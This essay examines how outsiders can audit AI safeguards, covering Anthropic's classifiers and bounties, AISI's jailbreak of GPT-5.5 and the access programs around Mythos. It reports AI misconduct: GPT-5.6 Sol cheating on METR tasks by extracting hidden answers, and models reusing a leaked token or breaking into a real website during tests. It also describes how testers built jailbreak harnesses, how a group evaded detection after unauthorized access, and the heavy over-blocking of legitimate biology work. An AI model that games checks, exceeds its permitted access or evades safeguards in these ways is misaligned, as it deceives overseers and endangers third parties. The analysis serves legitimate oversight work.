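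Contest rules can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in practice. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. But the first bounty paid out for half the expected detail, so participants had little reason to develop a stronger attack. Someone who seriously wants a weapon can also spend much longer than a contestant and has no reason to report what they find.

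The focus on universal jailbreaks assumes that attackers need help many times. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a trick that works only once would be of limited use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an attacker may be stuck on only a few points, in which case a single conversation could help a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges it is unsure about this. If Mowshowitz is right, the nine reports with answers to more than six of the ten questions in the first bounty matter more than the fact that no one fully succeeded.

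### Government testers

Specialists with better access have found attacks that bounty hunters missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Unlike customers, they could see the classifiers' scores. An attacker who sees the scores can tell whether changing a prompt brought it closer to getting through, even if the system still blocks it. Anthropic says the two bodies' findings helped it strengthen the system.

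Results for the staged version with two exchange classifiers depended on who tested it. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with "substantial effort and automated tools". They do not name these experts, but they thank government bodies and FAR.AI for testing various versions.

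Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. He thinks the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, but doubts that even it is close to the limit of what is possible. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a failed attack by such a team than to a bounty that nobody wins.

### Harmless questions and dangerous ones

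A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms rather than delay the model's release for other uses by weeks or months.

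In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology requests passed to Opus 5, the weaker model, by about 85 percent. Users can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research.

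An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. Most users will never notice a filter that blocks 0.05 percent of all conversations, but the refusals can still fall heavily on the few people who work with pathogens or toxins. Sharma and colleagues saw this problem in their first practical version, where false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Auditors should therefore ask for refusal rates by subject and profession.

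Outsiders can check whether an update reduces false alarms by sending harmless biology questions before and after it. On Fable 5 they can also see when the system switches models, which tells them that a classifier intervened and removes much of the ambiguity of an ordinary refusal. It is harder for them to check whether the new classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it still generally triggers for harmful requests and for research that could serve good or bad ends, but the company gives a percentage only for the reduction in fallbacks.

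### What customers cannot see

Even a large bounty tests only the version that participants attacked. To know what protects ordinary users, an outsider needs information that only Anthropic has.

| Open question | What Anthropic has published | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How suspicious must an exchange be before the system blocks it? | How researchers set thresholds in their studies | The live settings, with the date of each change |
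| Which models and products have the filter? | A list of models from February 2026 | An inventory of every route to each model, with logs showing that the filter ran |
| Which customers are exempt? | Approximate numbers | The register of exemptions and the vetting files |
| Which topics does the filter cover? | Constitutions from the 2025 study | The constitution now in use, with test results for each topic |
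| What has changed since the last test? | A general statement that changes are frequent | A version history, with test results for each version |

According to the February list, Anthropic ran the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and two older models, but not on Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4, which it considered less dangerous. That may be reasonable, but a customer who had read only the research papers would not know about it.

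Exemptions are harder to detect from outside, because someone testing an ordinary account cannot see what an exempt one receives. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for users with US security clearances, does not require the classifiers, and Anthropic set no limit on the number of users. A few hundred other people had exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations to individual employees instead of the whole organization. It vets applicants manually but has withheld some details of the process for public safety reasons, so an outside auditor would have to examine the files in confidence.

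Anthropic also reports that it has repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper to run. It generally runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change, but it decides which changes are significant. Its current bounty pays up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public depends on Anthropic for the results.

Other parts of the system can change without much notice. Anthropic said in its May 2025 safeguards report that it planned to use more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough. Someone still relying on the May 2025 report would have counted on a second check that Anthropic no longer emphasized.

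### Eleven months without the filter

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the most serious published lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

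A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have noticed that any were missing. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with modest resources.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring about past use, but it depends on one model's ability to spot dangerous biology in 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thinks discovering this gap makes it more likely that others exist. It raised its assessment of the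 risk in February from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

Contractors exploited another flaw on the same platforms to get an Anthropic API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. After a tip from outside, Anthropic confirmed the problem and closed the route the same day.

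Jailbreak testing on the public product would not have revealed either problem. An auditor with access to internal records could probably have found the first one by comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers scored. Mowshowitz says that if people claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route to the model that the classifiers didn't cover.

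### When someone else has the weights

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. This is true even of the probe, which reads the model's activations but does not change them, so the model gives the same answers without it.

Someone who stole the model's weights would still face its refusal training but could remove it by fine-tuning. In February 2026, Anthropic believed its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from that assessment.

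The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier to go with it. Companies that offer the model to customers may well choose to run the classifier, but the developer cannot make them. For a closed model, how well this layer holds up depends on how well the company guards the weights and on who inside it can switch the filter off. The contractor lapse required only a single flag, so an auditor should examine those internal controls as closely as the classifiers.

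## GPT-5.5: when the version tested is not the version released

A developer can change the filters around a model at any time, and a test of the old filters is then weak evidence about the new ones. This happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards before the release, and OpenAI changed them in response. AISI could not check whether the changes worked.

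### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

GPT-5.5 was good enough at hacking for its safeguards to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates its cybersecurity capability as "High", one level below "Critical". The model completed AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An expert would need an estimated 20 hours to carry out the same attack. The simulation left out many of the defences that real networks have.

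OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added a monitor that reads conversations about cybersecurity and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and vetted security professionals can apply for looser limits.

AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Experts took only six hours to develop it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the testers used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build a custom program around the model. The program inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it there from turn to turn, even after the safeguards had blocked an answer. An attacker who has built such a program can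 reuse it or share it with others.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI does not say what the issue was.

### The evidence for the fix

For its own evidence, OpenAI asked other outside experts to attack the cyber safeguards, including during long agentic tasks. It reports that later configurations held up better against attacks that had worked before. At launch, the safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak these experts had found and OpenAI had verified.

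This is decent evidence that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities those experts found, but weak evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI does not report how many people took part, how long they spent, or how many new attempts they made on the final configuration. The statement also covers only jailbreaks "from these campaigns", so it does not establish that the final safeguards stopped AISI's attack.

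A developer can block a known attack without doing much to stop the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from the successor model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the early safeguards on, the attacker solved 10 percent of the tasks, and after further changes, none. Yet AISI found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of the model's cyber safeguards.

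Within days of GPT-5.5's release, Shakeel Hashim argued in the newsletter Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards were good enough (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). He accepted that they may have been, and that account monitoring gives some extra protection, but objected that companies assess their own safeguards and then decide for themselves whether to release. His objection seems right in this case. AISI had done the hard part by finding the flaw, and the missing step was to check the repaired system.

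There is no public sign that AISI later retested GPT-5.5's safeguards. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI still stated in the web version of the system card that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration. No post title on AISI's blog through late October 2026 announces a retest, though AISI may have done one privately.

The closest thing to a published retest is AISI's work on GPT-5.6. OpenAI described that model's safeguards as its most robust to date, but AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Some of these jailbreaks worked for long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. If GPT-5.6's stronger safeguards kept failing, GPT-5.5's final safeguards would probably have failed too, at least against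 testers as skilled as AISI's.

### What government testers can see

Government testers have had better conditions at other times. Anthropic, for example, let AISI and its American counterpart see its classifiers' scores. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI custom configurations and non-public details of its safeguards' design. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Four private testing organizations had similar access through a custom connection that, according to OpenAI, "mirrors product behavior".

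Ordinary attackers don't get this feedback, so passing such a test would be impressive. A failure is a little harder to interpret, because an attacker without the feedback might need far longer than AISI did.

But a custom configuration is not the released product. Testers learn about the system the developer connects them to, and they depend on the developer to choose the right one. An auditor needs the deep test to measure a safeguard's strength and a separate check on the released product to establish its coverage. For GPT-5.5, AISI had done the deep test, but the configuration problem interfered with the check on the released product.

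The model itself can also change between a test and later use. After publishing its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint did better on the cyber tests and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, so the earlier results understated its abilities.

### Why evaluators ask for versions without safeguards

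Evaluators often want to test a version that differs from the public one. If a model refuses to write an exploit, a test of hacking skill records a failure even if the model could have written it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore gave both government institutes a version close to the one it planned to launch and another with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. The American testers mainly used the first and switched to the second when the first refused.

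Some evaluators correct for refusals in the scoring instead. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with the production classifiers off, and OpenAI reports the share of biology questions the model answered correctly, excluding those it refused. That is reasonable if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but if the model mostly refuses the advanced ones, the corrected score will overstate its capability.

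METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version, a term OpenAI also uses for models without trained refusals. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, well outside the range that METR considers reliable. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead judged that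 the model would not make fully automated AI research possible based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

All of that concerns what the model can do and, to some extent, how it behaves. METR did not try to get past OpenAI's classifiers, so its results don't measure how well those classifiers work. METR also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

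The striking results of AISI's December 2026 cyber tests make them easier to misread. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

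AISI ran these tests with safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, but they do not show whether a paying customer could do the same for $168. The customer would first have to get past the refusals, the monitor and the account rules, and the tests did not measure whether those would stop the attack.

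Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. For GPT-5.6, AISI's jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so a result with safeguards off was probably a fair estimate of what a successful attacker would get. If a jailbreak makes the model less capable, as some attacks on Claude did, a test with safeguards off would overstate the danger. Most of this confusion would go away if every evaluation report stated which kind of claim it supports and which safeguards were running, as OpenAI recommends.

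Removing safeguards for a test creates its own risks. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in August. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had internet access and no cyber classifiers. It reused an access token that another company's AI agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. At the security company Irregular, a mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI stressed that neither set-up reflected how it ordinarily deploys its models. That is a fair point about the configuration, but it doesn't show whether the normal safeguards would have stopped the same behavior.

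### One chatbot, two interfaces

Testers can also end up with the wrong safeguards without asking for them. In October 2026 a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14 percent of that month's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The figure was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot, and one in ten for ChatGPT.

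Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). This is plausible, as the web interface and the API can run with different system prompts, search tools and filters. The nonprofit answered that it had got similar results on the web interface.

Repeating the test on the website was the right response, but how much it shows depends on the number of questions. Suppose Claude gets 33 of 100 questions wrong through the API and 25 of 100 on the website. The 8-point gap is only about 1.25 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. To detect a real gap of that size four times out of five, the testers would need about 500 questions on each interface. A small test could therefore produce "comparable" results even if a safeguard on the website prevented about a quarter of the errors.

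Anthropic could have settled more by saying which safeguards were missing from the API and what effect they have. If they were missing, people using Claude through other companies' apps may not have had them either, so the API result is the relevant one for those users.

### Comparing samples of answers

An auditor can sometimes tell from the outside whether two services run the same model. A language model's output is partly random, so one model will give different answers to the same prompt. But if both services run the same model, each answer should appear about equally often on both when the prompt is repeated many times.

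Suppose an auditor asks for the name of a random animal 200 times on the version it tested before release, and 200 times on the public service:

| Answer | Tested version | Public service | Expected if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Owl | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Otter | 40 | 60 | 50 |

For each of the six counts, the auditor squares the difference from the expected number and divides by that number. Adding up the results gives the chi-squared statistic:

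χ² = 2 × (15²/85 + 5²/65 + 10²/50) ≈ 10.06

With three possible answers, two identical services would produce a χ² of 10.06 or higher about 0.65 percent of the time (e^(−10.06/2)), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the services differ in some way. With only 20 answers from each service in the same proportions, χ² would be about 1, and identical services would produce a value at least that high about 60 percent of the time.

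A provider can make detection much harder by sending only some requests to a different model. If one request in five goes to the substitute, the differences in the table shrink to a fifth. The auditor then needs about 25 times as many answers, or 5,000 from each service, to get equally strong evidence.

Real tests compare longer answers to many prompts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected a range of altered models with a median success rate of 77.4 percent, using an average of ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Providers often compress models to save money, which slightly changes the answers, so a difference need not mean fraud.

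Other methods need more information or look for larger differences. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but many services do not reveal those probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods relying on text alone have difficulty detecting compressed models and substitutions that a provider makes only some of the time.

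A fingerprint identifies a model by its characteristic answers to a few chosen questions. *LLMmap* (2025) could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy after as few as eight questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) fingerprinted well-known models sold by unofficial resellers, and the resellers' models failed about 46 percent of the identity checks. Fingerprints are well suited to catching a reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one, but less suited to a case like GPT-5.5, where the name and probably most of the model's behavior stayed the same.

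A more basic problem with these methods is that they can miss differences in safeguards. A cyber classifier does nothing when someone asks for a random animal, so two services can match perfectly on harmless prompts even if only one has the filter. The auditor has to compare how often each service blocks harmful and borderline requests. Borderline requests are especially useful because a small change in the blocking threshold affects them first.

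AISI could in principle have done this with GPT-5.5 by saving the blocked and answered requests from its tests and sending them to the public product. A clear difference in the results would have shown that OpenAI had changed something, but AISI would have had to attack the new safeguards again to learn whether they were stronger against other attacks. Matching results can also be misleading if the developer recognizes the test requests or the tester's account and treats them differently.

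### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is meant to let an auditor identify the software a computer is running from a statement signed by its hardware, instead of guessing from outputs. Some server processors and AI chips contain a secret key that their manufacturer can vouch for. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads. An auditor sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

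Apple already uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. An iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection.

Attestation could have linked AISI's test of GPT-5.5 to the public product. AISI would have recorded the hash of the configuration it tested, and anyone could later have checked whether the live servers reported the same hash. If the problem was that OpenAI had connected AISI to the wrong configuration, a mismatch would also have revealed that early.

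The statement covers only what the machine hashes. If the hash includes the model's weights but not the classifier, the system prompt or the blocking threshold, the operator can change whatever was left out without affecting the hash. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months without their biological filter because of a single software flag. Attestation would have caught that only if the hash had included the flag and somebody had known its correct value. Attestation also has to cover every route to the model, since a signed statement from one server doesn't cover requests that go to another.

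Frequent updates are a further difficulty because every change to a classifier produces a new hash, even if it only fixes a spelling mistake in a log message. Auditors would need the developer to explain each change, and both sides would need rules on which changes require a new test. Attestation would at least stop a developer from making changes without anyone noticing.

The chips are not fully secure either. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract secret attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines, which would let an attacker sign false statements. They also showed that the attack undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. It requires physical access to the server, which is hard for an outside hacker to get but easy for a company that owns the data center,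 the party an auditor would be checking.

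## Claude Mythos Preview and Trusted Access for Cyber: restricting who may use a model

Access rules determine who may use a model, and even a perfect check of the software on its server would not show who is using it. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its best hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to organizations it had picked, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely but reserved some of its cybersecurity abilities for users it had vetted.

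### Withholding a model or some of its abilities

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs before it could release models of this kind widely. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply. The announcement did not cover how Anthropic would check the identity of partners' employees, what it would log, or what would lead it to revoke a partner's access.

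OpenAI had started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to attack it, and the wording does not reveal which. OpenAI therefore looks at who is asking. By April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced. Willison (2026), a programmer, notes in a blog post of the same title that individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes.

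OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted users got the same model with classifiers that blocked less security work, such as analyzing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive but did not intend to be much more capable.

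OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. When a user asked for a program to exploit the flaw, the standard version refused and the version for vetted users wrote one. When the user asked for an attack on a live website, the version for vetted users refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and used it to break into a local test service.

In these examples, the access rule determined which classifier settings a customer got and, at the top level, which model weights, but it did not block anything itself. A test result from one account therefore holds only for accounts at the same level.

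OpenAI said it would monitor vetted users for misuse. It also warned that it might limit access for customers whose data it does not keep, because it can see less of what they do. From June 1, individuals using its most permissive models had to use login methods that resist phishing.

With GPT-5.5, a jailbreak such as AISI's could give an ordinary customer the abilities that OpenAI reserved for vetted ones. Withholding the whole model avoids this problem because people without access can't try to jailbreak it, but the protection then depends entirely on keeping unapproved people from logging in.

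### The Mythos leak

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since April 7, the first day of Anthropic's restriction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

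One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces part of the Bloomberg story, reports that the group guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones. Those details had come out in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models and that, to avoid detection, it stuck to tasks such as building simple websites.

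Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's systems or affected its own. This may be the same episode described in Anthropic's August risk report, in which contractors had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks.

An outsider testing Anthropic's products could not have detected the leak, because nothing about the public service had changed. It became public because someone who knew about it talked to a reporter. In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, Hart quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said Anthropic can log and track the use of its models and so should have been able to stop unauthorized access.

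That seems right, but Anthropic would have found nothing by searching the logs for hacking requests, since the group was making websites. Checking who used Mythos Preview against who was allowed to use it would probably have exposed the group, if Anthropic had a list of approved individuals and not just approved companies.

Such a list would have been long. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He also thought that if a random Discord group could get access, China already had it. He offered no evidence for this, but the worry is fair given how simple the group's method was.

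### The June withdrawal

By June, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. On June 12, the US government overrode the access rules for both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models.

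Anthropic responded by disabling both models. It described the order as covering only people who were not US nationals, but it presumably had no quick way to identify those users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

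Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI initially did so.

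Any customer could confirm that Fable 5 was no longer available. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic's foreign employees had lost internal access to it, or tell from their own accounts who was on the list for GPT-5.6.

### The rules in December 2026

Both companies have since rewritten their programs, which now look much more alike. On October 6 Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. OpenAI's program is now called Daybreak and has a Blue and a Red tier. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

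| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Defense Access: individuals and organizations. Red Team Access: organizations that test security by simulating attacks, up to 75 users each. Specialized Access: testers of critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | Blue: adults and organizations. Red: approved organizations |
| Identity check | Government ID, sometimes with a live selfie; business registration for organizations; evidence of security work for the higher tiers | Identity verification for individuals; a review of each organization |
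| What approval unlocks | Mythos models, and fewer cyber blocks on these and other recent models | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models. Red: also on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus special cyber models |
| What the company keeps | Data for safety monitoring, for 30 days with Mythos models; some customers are exempt | Approval brings no exemption from data retention; customers need a separate agreement |
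| How access ends | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it after activity that breaks its policies | Individuals can lose it if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying plan |

Anthropic asks for fairly concrete evidence from applicants for Red Team Access. A security firm can qualify with a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier automatically, so an auditor should ask whether they all went through the same review.

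Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's approach is therefore now close to OpenAI's original design, in which everyone can use the model and vetted users get looser safeguards, and it shares that design's vulnerability to jailbreaks.

OpenAI has tightened its highest levels of access. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and even a Red organization needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals need a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. OpenAI seems to have postponed that requirement from September 1, the deadline given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, to October 1, the date now on its help page.

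### Checking the guest list

A tester with only black-box access can apply to a program and see whether the company accepts the application. If 20 unqualified people apply and the company rejects them all, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate at which it wrongly accepts such applicants is still about 14 percent. The applications would also have to be honest and come from people who plainly fall short of the requirements. Testing the program with forged passports would require consent from the company and probably from the authorities.

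The tester can also check whether the tiers differ by sending the same requests from an ordinary account and a vetted one, as OpenAI did in its React example. But Daybreak's reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch them on. A tester who forgot this would wrongly conclude that approval changes nothing.

White-box access doesn't tell an auditor who may use a model. Anthropic sells one model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, under two sets of rules, and an auditor couldn't find those rules in the weights. GPT-5.5-Cyber had its own training, so an auditor could learn from its weights how readily it helps with an attack, but not who was allowed to use it.

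Nearly all the evidence is in customer lists, approval files and usage logs. An auditor who can see these can draw a random sample of approvals and check the documents behind each one. If all the files in a sample of 300 are in order, fewer than about 1 percent of all approvals are likely to be faulty. The arithmetic is the same as for refusals, but here the sample can actually be random.

But checking a sample of approvals would have missed the Mythos leak, because nobody had approved the group. To find intruders, the auditor has to start from the usage logs and check whether each session in a sample traces back to a named, approved person. The logs also have to include traffic through contractors and cloud services, or the sample will leave out the routes where a leak is most likely.

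The records can reveal mistakes that even the vetted users would not notice. OpenAI acknowledges that a technical fault in its identity verification led it to remove Blue access from the affected accounts and ask their owners to reapply. It does not say on its help page how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. An auditor could answer both questions from the approval files.

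The logs may not exist for some customers, because Anthropic lets certain organizations in its program use the models with "zero data retention", meaning that it does not store their requests and answers. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new system as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The data would be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. An auditor might then need permission from the customer as well as from Anthropic, and a customer that had misused the model would have a reason to refuse.

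### Who is left out

The obvious objection to limiting a model to approved users is that most defenders are excluded. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI made the objection in general terms a week after Anthropic's announcement, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

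Anthropic largely accepts that access has to widen. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people will probably need the most advanced tools. It started with organizations whose software flaws would do the most damage, and estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, so a head start for defenders is valuable but short.

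In April that was a reasonable defense of keeping the list short, but a weaker one for not publishing entry criteria. The October tiers are an improvement because rejected applicants can at least see which requirements they didn't meet. OpenAI's principle has also proved hard to keep. Individuals cannot apply for Red, and OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that leaves it a lot of discretion.

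Foreign governments have a stronger complaint, because the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier and in June cut off every foreign user of two models without publishing its order. Anthropic says it has partners abroad and wants more, but it cannot promise that they will keep their access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, though it says it may add more.

People who get access may have to give up some privacy. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to collect selfies and create a template of the user's face geometry. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but does not copy them or train models on them. An auditor would need to see Persona's records as well as Anthropic's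 to check those promises. Security teams may worry more about the 30 days of stored data, since their requests can contain details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to address that concern, but it was not yet generally available in early December.

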